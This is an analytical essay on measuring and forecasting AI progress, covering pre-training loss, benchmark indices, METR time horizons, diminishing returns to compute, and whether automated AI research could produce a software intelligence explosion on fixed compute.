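The improvement in 2026 is probably real, since OpenAI reports that new mathematical abilities appeared with it, but the sevenfold change in pace is much less certain.

### More compute or better methods?

More compute, a better recipe and better data all lower loss, so even a perfect measurement of loss couldn't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. OpenAI's chart shows only the combined result of all three. Its horizontal axis is release date, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis.

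Magic's recent results show how much methods can contribute. Its recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, in a run that would cost around $0.5 million. When Magic increased the compute tenfold, its model had a lower loss than every open base model, which shows that the gains from better methods and more compute add to each other.

OpenAI attributes its steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without dividing the credit between them, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. Anthropic's figures suggest that methods mattered a lot there. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total, and many used far less. The largest ones, such as Mythos, could be exceptions.

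OpenAI also doesn't know the irreducible loss for its code, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 removes 36% of the avoidable error if the irreducible loss is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. Near the irreducible loss, a small change in loss can represent a large change in the model, so progress could appear to slow on the chart while models were still improving quickly.

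Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning at 0.91, and models below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz objects that nearly everything about AI improves over time, so two trends can coincide without one causing the other. For example, reinforcement learning improved during the same years but doesn't affect these losses.

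### What the benchmark index adds

The ECI covers the training that loss leaves out. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

**P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(S − d)))**

P is the expected score, S is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as S passes d. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting adjusts all the capabilities and difficulties together until they best reproduce the known results. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, this puts a model from 2023 on the same scale as one from 2026, even if they share no benchmark.

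Epoch AI defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the gap between those two models. It estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 formula, in which capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, gives an estimate of what compute contributes. In their original units, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 a year and better recipes add 0.30. If the total, 0.57, corresponds to 14 points, then ten times the compute adds nine or ten points. This is approximate because the fitted effect of compute comes from a few Llama models and the two trends cover different periods.

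Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 looks better here than its reputation suggests. It scored ten points above GPT-4o, about the gain expected at the recent rate of progress for the roughly nine months between their releases. It suffered by comparison with o1, which came out earlier and scored higher with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

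Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Models kept improving during the flat part of OpenAI's loss curve because developers had found cheaper ways to improve them than a larger pre-training run.

### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

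Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To compare how well they forecast, it fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months of results, then added one more model and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking which curve fits the past best, since a flexible curve can follow the noise in old data and still forecast badly.

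Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for models that reason at length and another for those that don't. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuous acceleration.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have emphasised in reinforcement learning. This difference would explain the result if the speed-up is mostly confined to skills developers have trained for. Another possible explanation is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too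 little to detect a change.

The three measures on which progress accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They are good evidence of faster progress in those subjects but weak evidence about other fields, such as legal advice.

METR looked for a more recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models are consistent with steady progress interrupted by one jump at Mythos. A single jump is roughly what one would expect from a single large increase in model size. That explanation no longer fitted when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. With those included, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

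There may have been both a one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. If so, part of METR's doubling is a one-off return to a larger model, and extending the faster trend would exaggerate future progress. There are too few data points to determine how large that part is. The jump also doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because Anthropic kept improving its methods as it built larger models.

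Time horizons have risen most dramatically of all, but they have also become hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

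The last figure, for Opus 4.6, is double that of GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. But its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that it reliably failed. The apparent acceleration at the end of this series could be noise.

### The scaling paradox

Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that progress has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4e21, 3e23 and 2e25 FLOP, so each model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. People would normally consider a method a failure if it needed that large an increase in resources for one noticeable improvement.

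He makes the point more precisely with Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. Loss falls as compute to the power of 0.05. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, then:

**C = k × a^20**

C is the training compute, a is the accuracy and k is a constant. Doubling accuracy, which means halving loss, takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the work grows as a fixed power of what they want to achieve, but in practice that power is rarely higher than three. Ord says they would rarely call a problem tractable if the power were as high as 20. He considers the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

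He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem. A recipe that is three times as efficient cuts k to a third but leaves the exponent at 20, so the next doubling of accuracy is as hard as before.

The exponent of 20 overstates the problem because it comes from a formula that leaves out irreducible loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times the compute, an exponent between five and six. Irreducible loss also makes Chinchilla's curve bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Ord counts this bend against scaling, but it would appear even if the avoidable loss kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of compute.

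He is mostly right about algorithms. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers did improve the exponent, but the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested barely changed it.

Returns still diminish steeply after these corrections, but a technology can still advance under such returns. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that chess programs and weather forecasts also needed exponentially more compute for steady gains, and both improved for decades. Ord gives two reasons why AI developers carried on. The largest runs were so cheap when researchers discovered the scaling laws that companies could afford to scale them up thousands of times, and a system able to do much of the world's work would repay an enormous cost.

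In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. She concludes that developers who concentrate on scale neglect more promising sources of progress.

Plenty of evidence since 2024 supports her. Claude 3.6 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 at coding, o3 beat it on the overall index, and Magic matched a rival that had used 50 times the compute. Compute alone is clearly a bad predictor of which model is best. But these comparisons are all between different methods, so they don't show that extra compute has stopped helping any particular method. Magic's model improved when the company used ten times more compute. A small model that beats last year's large one usually has a larger version, made with the same recipe, that is better still.

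### Small gains and long tasks

The most direct reply to the pessimists is that a small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference to a long task. Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is p^n. The length at which a model finishes half its tasks is:

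**n = ln 0.5/ln p**

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable task ten times as long, but a benchmark of short questions would show almost no progress. For small error rates, the manageable length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

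Applying the formula to METR's estimates gives GPT-4 about a 16% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6 about a 0.1% chance. This arithmetic doesn't prove that the models fail in that way.

It assumes, first, that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that 30% of tasks contain one step the model can't do. It then finishes at most 70% of tasks, however reliable it is on everything else. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% still makes the tasks it finishes half the time about ten times longer, from roughly 33 steps to 336. But it can't succeed 80% of the time at any length. Someone who needs dependable work would see no benefit until the developer taught the model the missing step.

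METR's data suggest that tasks do vary in this way. If steps were equal and independent, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In its first study of time horizons, in 2025, METR found that it was only about a fifth.

The formula also assumes that a model is as reliable at the end of a task as at the beginning. Sinha and colleagues' own experiments contradict this. Models made more mistakes when the text they were working from included their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason did. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by just 0.001 percentage points per step, the 50% length drops from 693 steps to about 285.

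Other departures from the formula help the model. An agent can test its work and correct mistakes before they do damage. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it can handle tasks as long as a model that gets 99.9% of steps right can.

Despite these objections, fewer errors still allow longer tasks, but the exact multiplier doesn't hold and may be smaller in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people, so a step can fail for reasons that benchmarks don't test.

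### Diminishing on which measure?

Sinha's reply also leaves part of Ord's argument standing. Tasks can grow much longer as accuracy improves and still grow more slowly than the compute that pays for the improvement. With methods unchanged, the estimates in this and earlier sections imply roughly these returns:

| Measure | Ten times the training compute | 100 times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
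| Avoidable loss | falls by a third | falls by a little over half |
| ECI | 9 or 10 points higher | 19 points higher |
| Time horizon | nearly 3 times as long | about 8 times as long |
| Economic value | not measured | not measured |

Returns measured by **loss** are clearly diminishing. Each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last but removes less error, because less avoidable error remains.

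Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points on Epoch AI's index, so the return on each extra FLOP diminishes. This is partly a result of how Epoch AI built the scale. A straight line on the index over time is compatible with explosive growth in another measure. For example, Epoch AI has to take the logarithm of METR's time horizons to make their trend roughly straight.

Returns look best when measured by **task length**. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, so each doubling adds more time than the one before. A one-hour horizon would grow by 22 minutes with the first doubling, 30 with the second and 42 with the third. But horizons grow more slowly than compute, so each FLOP adds less time than it used to. The hours that Anthropic and OpenAI have gained since 2023 came from better methods as well as larger runs.

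**Economic value** could rise faster or slower than any of these. A company might hand over a 100-step job only if the AI usually gets it right. At 99% accuracy per step, the AI finishes 37% of such jobs correctly, and someone has to check them all. At 99.9% it finishes 90%, which may be enough to change how the company works. At 99.99% it finishes 99%, a much smaller gain for this job, though the extra accuracy would make longer jobs practical. The value of further accuracy gains therefore depends on how many jobs are just beyond what models can do now. Such a threshold may partly explain the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores, though that rise isn't a measured return on training compute.

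Ord acknowledges that financial returns might grow faster than costs. If so, the few companies that can afford the largest runs would have reason to spend as much as they could, despite poor returns on every technical measure. They can continue as long as each model earns enough money, or attracts enough investment, to pay for the next.

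## What happens to AI progress if compute grows more slowly?

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress will probably slow roughly in proportion, as long as researchers need ever more compute to find better methods. The main exception would be AI that does AI research well enough to keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips. Whether that can happen depends on how much past software progress would have occurred without larger training runs, and outsiders have little data on this.

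### How forecasts use effective compute

A forecaster who has projected effective compute still needs a rule for turning it into capability. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based hers on the human brain. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, then projected when developers would have that much, counting better methods as extra compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, her first forecast of human-level AI centred on about 2050, and an update moved it to about 2040. The original date now looks late partly because she underestimated software progress.

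Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop, because AI that can do part of AI research should speed up the rest. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced the brain with METR's time horizon.

| Model | Main inputs | How effective compute becomes capability |
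|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in training compute and software efficiency | AI matches humans once effective compute reaches a level estimated from the brain |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same, plus AI's contribution to AI research | More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Compute for training, experiments and running AI coders; human researchers; the time horizon trend | More effective compute lengthens the horizon, then improves AI's coding and its judgement about which experiments to run |

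How time horizons are assumed to grow with effective compute can matter more than the compute projection. With one developer's settings, the AI Futures Model gave 2029 as the median date for AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. Those settings assume that horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. Assuming steady exponential growth instead moved the date to 2034. The model's slower projected growth in compute and staff, compared with an earlier model, added only about a year.

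### When software progress depends on compute

A forecaster who projects compute and software separately may assume that software keeps improving at its old rate when compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues link the two, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They start with two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of current methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, dA/dt is the rate at which methods improve, E is the compute used for experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means finding improvements gets harder at a faster rate.

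If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew faster, new improvements would become too hard to find with the available experiments. For example, if experimental compute doubles every year and λ/β is 0.5, efficiency eventually doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a developer always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. This gives:

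**horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth**

Growth here means doublings per year, and s is the number of horizon doublings from each doubling of training compute if methods don't change. The paper estimates s at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so each doubling of research compute should produce about 0.89 doublings of the horizon. Nearly half of that comes through better methods, so a forecaster who counted only the effect of smaller training runs would miss almost half of the slowdown.

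The result is useful for forecasting only if s stays constant. Horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates between about 2019 and 2025, as they would if s were constant. To check this further, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's developer had balanced parameters and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which suggests returns may diminish.

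For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumed that growth then continued at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The forecasts imply these delays compared with extending the old horizon trend:

| Milestone | Returns to training compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2 years |
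| One-week tasks, 50% success | Diminishing | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Constant | 7 years |

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives a year late, while one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

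The model leaves out research labour, both human and AI. A million automated researchers would not change its forecast unless they also had more compute, so it assumes that software progress cannot accelerate itself. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the forecast as valid only until such acceleration begins. When they added human researchers to the model, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

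### Is compute already slowing?

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That quarterly total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

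The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts growth in the world's total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. The largest runs have therefore been taking a rising share of the world's chips or running for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. If both rates held and the largest run used 1% of the world's capacity, the largest run about seven years later would need all of it.

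A leading company's compute can grow faster than the chip market for a while. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic's spending on compute as rising fourfold a year. But if a developer's research compute eventually grew only as fast as chip sales, Whitfill and colleagues' rule would imply a modest slowdown. In their data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, and the horizon doubled about every seven months. Under their rule, if research compute doubled every nine months, the horizon would too.

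Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted a sharper slowdown in compute growth by around 2029, when investment or chip factories might reach their limits. It estimated that AI chips were using about 15% of the relevant factory capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry needed more factories. It also predicted that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth did. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such lag, so the delays they project may start too early.

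METR found that progress at Anthropic has been faster since October 2025, which may be an exception to the proportional rule. According to a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it.

This doesn't rule out compute as a cause, because experiments use compute too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics attribute the gains to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute. Others, it reports, point out that Anthropic removed much of the data from METR's public report. The finding suggests that AI research labour matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assume, but because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, the finding can't show what would happen if that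 growth stopped.

### Could AI keep improving on fixed compute?

Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research, and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty, progress accelerates. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that the evidence made this plausible.

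The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r. Davidson defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so it quadruples. If r is 0.5, it rises by half a doubling, or 1.41-fold.

Suppose researchers have done 100 units of research so far, and a company's AI researchers now do 100 units a year. It would take them a year to double the total to 200.

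If r is 2, that year of work makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do 400 units of research a year. Doubling cumulative research again takes 200 more units, which the AI researchers finish in six months. Software efficiency then quadruples again, so they finish the next 400 units in three months.

If r is 0.5, the first year's work raises their output only to 141 units a year. At that rate, the next 200 units take 17 months. Their output then rises to 200 units a year, and the following 400 units take two years.

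| r | First doubling of research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Software gain after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 64× |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8× |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8× |

The threshold is 1 because each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. At r = 1, the AI researchers' output also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. For simplicity, the example assumes that the researchers' output stays fixed during each doubling and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. The penalty for working in parallel would lower r. And r could not stay at 2 forever, because the doublings would become infinitely fast after two years.

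Forecasters usually estimate r from history:

**r = growth rate of software efficiency/growth rate of research inputs**

If research inputs double every year and software improves threefold, or 1.6 doublings, r is 1.6. If software improves tenfold, r is 3.3. Uncertainty about software progress therefore makes r uncertain too. Growth in research inputs is also hard to measure, because they include researchers' skill and experimental compute as well as the number of staff.

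Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The figure of 0.95 for OpenAI comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025). It covers labour and experimental compute together, with labour given about two-thirds of the weight. If compute were fixed, only labour would grow, which implies an r of about 0.64.

The AI Futures Model addresses a similar question about AI's judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments. With one developer's settings, improvements in that judgement alone made progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

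Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the example where r is 2, ideas get harder to find at every step, but the AI researchers' output grows even faster.

### Do larger training runs inflate r?

Estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing quickly. If an invention saves more compute in larger runs, some of its measured gain came from the growth in compute rather than from research. Suppose a new method improves efficiency 1.1-fold when it is invented, but fourfold after training runs have grown 1,000-fold. Using the fourfold figure to estimate r would overstate what researchers could achieve with compute held fixed.

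Forethought uses results from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to estimate that software efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025 as training compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The slower rate would roughly halve r. Even that rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress would be much slower still in a period without a comparable invention.

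Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but argues that the correction is small if companies measure progress from one year to the next. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 3e25 FLOP in 2026. To match the 2026 model, the 2025 recipe would need 1e26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about three. To remove the effect of extra compute, it should instead train the 2026 recipe with only 1e25 FLOP and compare that smaller model with the 2025 recipe:

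| 2026 recipe trained with | 2025 recipe would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | about 3× |
| 1e25 FLOP | 2.5e25 FLOP | 2.5× |

The correction is much smaller than Forethought's because its baseline is last year's recipe, which already includes the Transformer, while Forethought's baseline is a network that predates it.

Even a small correction can matter when r is near the threshold. In Davidson's example, the measured gain before rounding is a factor of 3.3, or 1.74 doublings, and the corrected gain is 1.32 doublings. The correction lowers r by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress. His reply applies to the tenfold yearly gains they are rumoured to see internally, but not to public estimates that compare models many years apart.

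The corrected figure may still be too high, because growing compute also helps researchers discover methods. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent improvement is easier to notice in a larger run, where its advantage is greater. In Davidson's example, researchers developed the 2026 recipe while the company's compute was growing. Training a model on that recipe with less compute doesn't show whether they would have found the recipe without that growth.

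However, larger runs could also make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute reveals new kinds of improvement, a company that automated AI research when runs used 1e32 FLOP might find many methods that work at that scale but are useless at 1e27. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the compute bottleneck more weight than Davidson does. Many estimates of r assume that software progress is threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would roughly double r if nothing else changed. However, he thinks existing models of software progress are badly flawed because they don't count larger training runs as one of its sources. AI systems doing research might avoid the bottleneck by finding methods that give large gains at today's scale, but he suspects such methods are rare,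 since humans would probably have found them already.

Ho's objection applies less to progress that comes from data. If most gains come from better practice problems and examples, automated researchers might keep producing them without larger training runs. Overall, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, and he sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

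### Would automated researchers run out of data?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow automated research but not stop it from accelerating. The amount of data matters least, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, and software progress includes learning more from less data.

Data quality is a greater problem. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts for worked examples and by building practice tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes time and compute. It can do this to some extent by thinking for longer, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

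AI may also understand its own inventions poorly. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but no such material would exist for a method an AI had just invented. AI researchers could write it, or develop models that learn from fewer examples, but either would take effort away from other research.

Forethought expects these delays to be proportionally about the same at every stage. If each doubling takes 50% longer, doublings of 12, 6 and 3 months become 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But progress can stop accelerating if the delays grow proportionally larger. If shortages of data made the first doubling take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect the proportion to stay steady, but there is no direct evidence, because nobody has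 yet trained models mainly on data of better than human quality.

Forethought also concedes that scale-dependent methods might halve r, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. It treats this problem as a shortage of compute rather than data.

### What would a limit on training runs achieve?

The same disagreement affects proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement discussed by Forethought would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP. Under the draft's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 1e26 FLOP now would fit under the cap after about four years. To prevent this, the draft would also restrict research into better methods. If software progress were half as fast without larger training runs, the same ability would take about eight years to fit under the cap, and the case for restricting research would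 be weaker.

Some measurements suggest that the cap would fail much sooner. MIRI's median estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold a year. At that rate, the same ability would be possible under the cap in about 20 months. But part of the decline came from distillation, so the decline would probably slow if nobody could train new large models.

Forethought is more doubtful about the opposite policy, which would let training runs grow to 1e32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research into methods. Larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements so obvious that even a badly built version of a new method might clearly beat the old one.

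### What could developers measure?

AI companies could resolve much of this disagreement with data that they either have already or could collect:

- **Gains at fixed compute.** Davidson asks companies to train each new recipe with the previous year's compute and publish the gain. A result close to the ordinary yearly gain would support his view, and a result near half of it on a logarithmic scale would support the sceptics.
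- **Gains at several scales.** Ho wants researchers to remove improvements one at a time from much larger models than Gundlach and colleagues could afford. This would show whether the gains still grow with compute at the scale of current models.
- **Research with less compute.** A company could give similar teams different compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop automated research.
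- **Gains after pre-training.** If companies published how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, outsiders could estimate how quickly its efficiency improves.
- **Research inputs.** Estimating r also requires the growth in staff, experimental compute and work done by AI. Without these figures, even a perfect measurement of software progress couldn't show whether r is above 1.

In Davidson's example, using the new recipe to train a model at the previous year's scale would take a third of the compute used to train the company's latest model. In practice it might take much less, because developers already fit scaling curves to smaller runs and could estimate the result from those.
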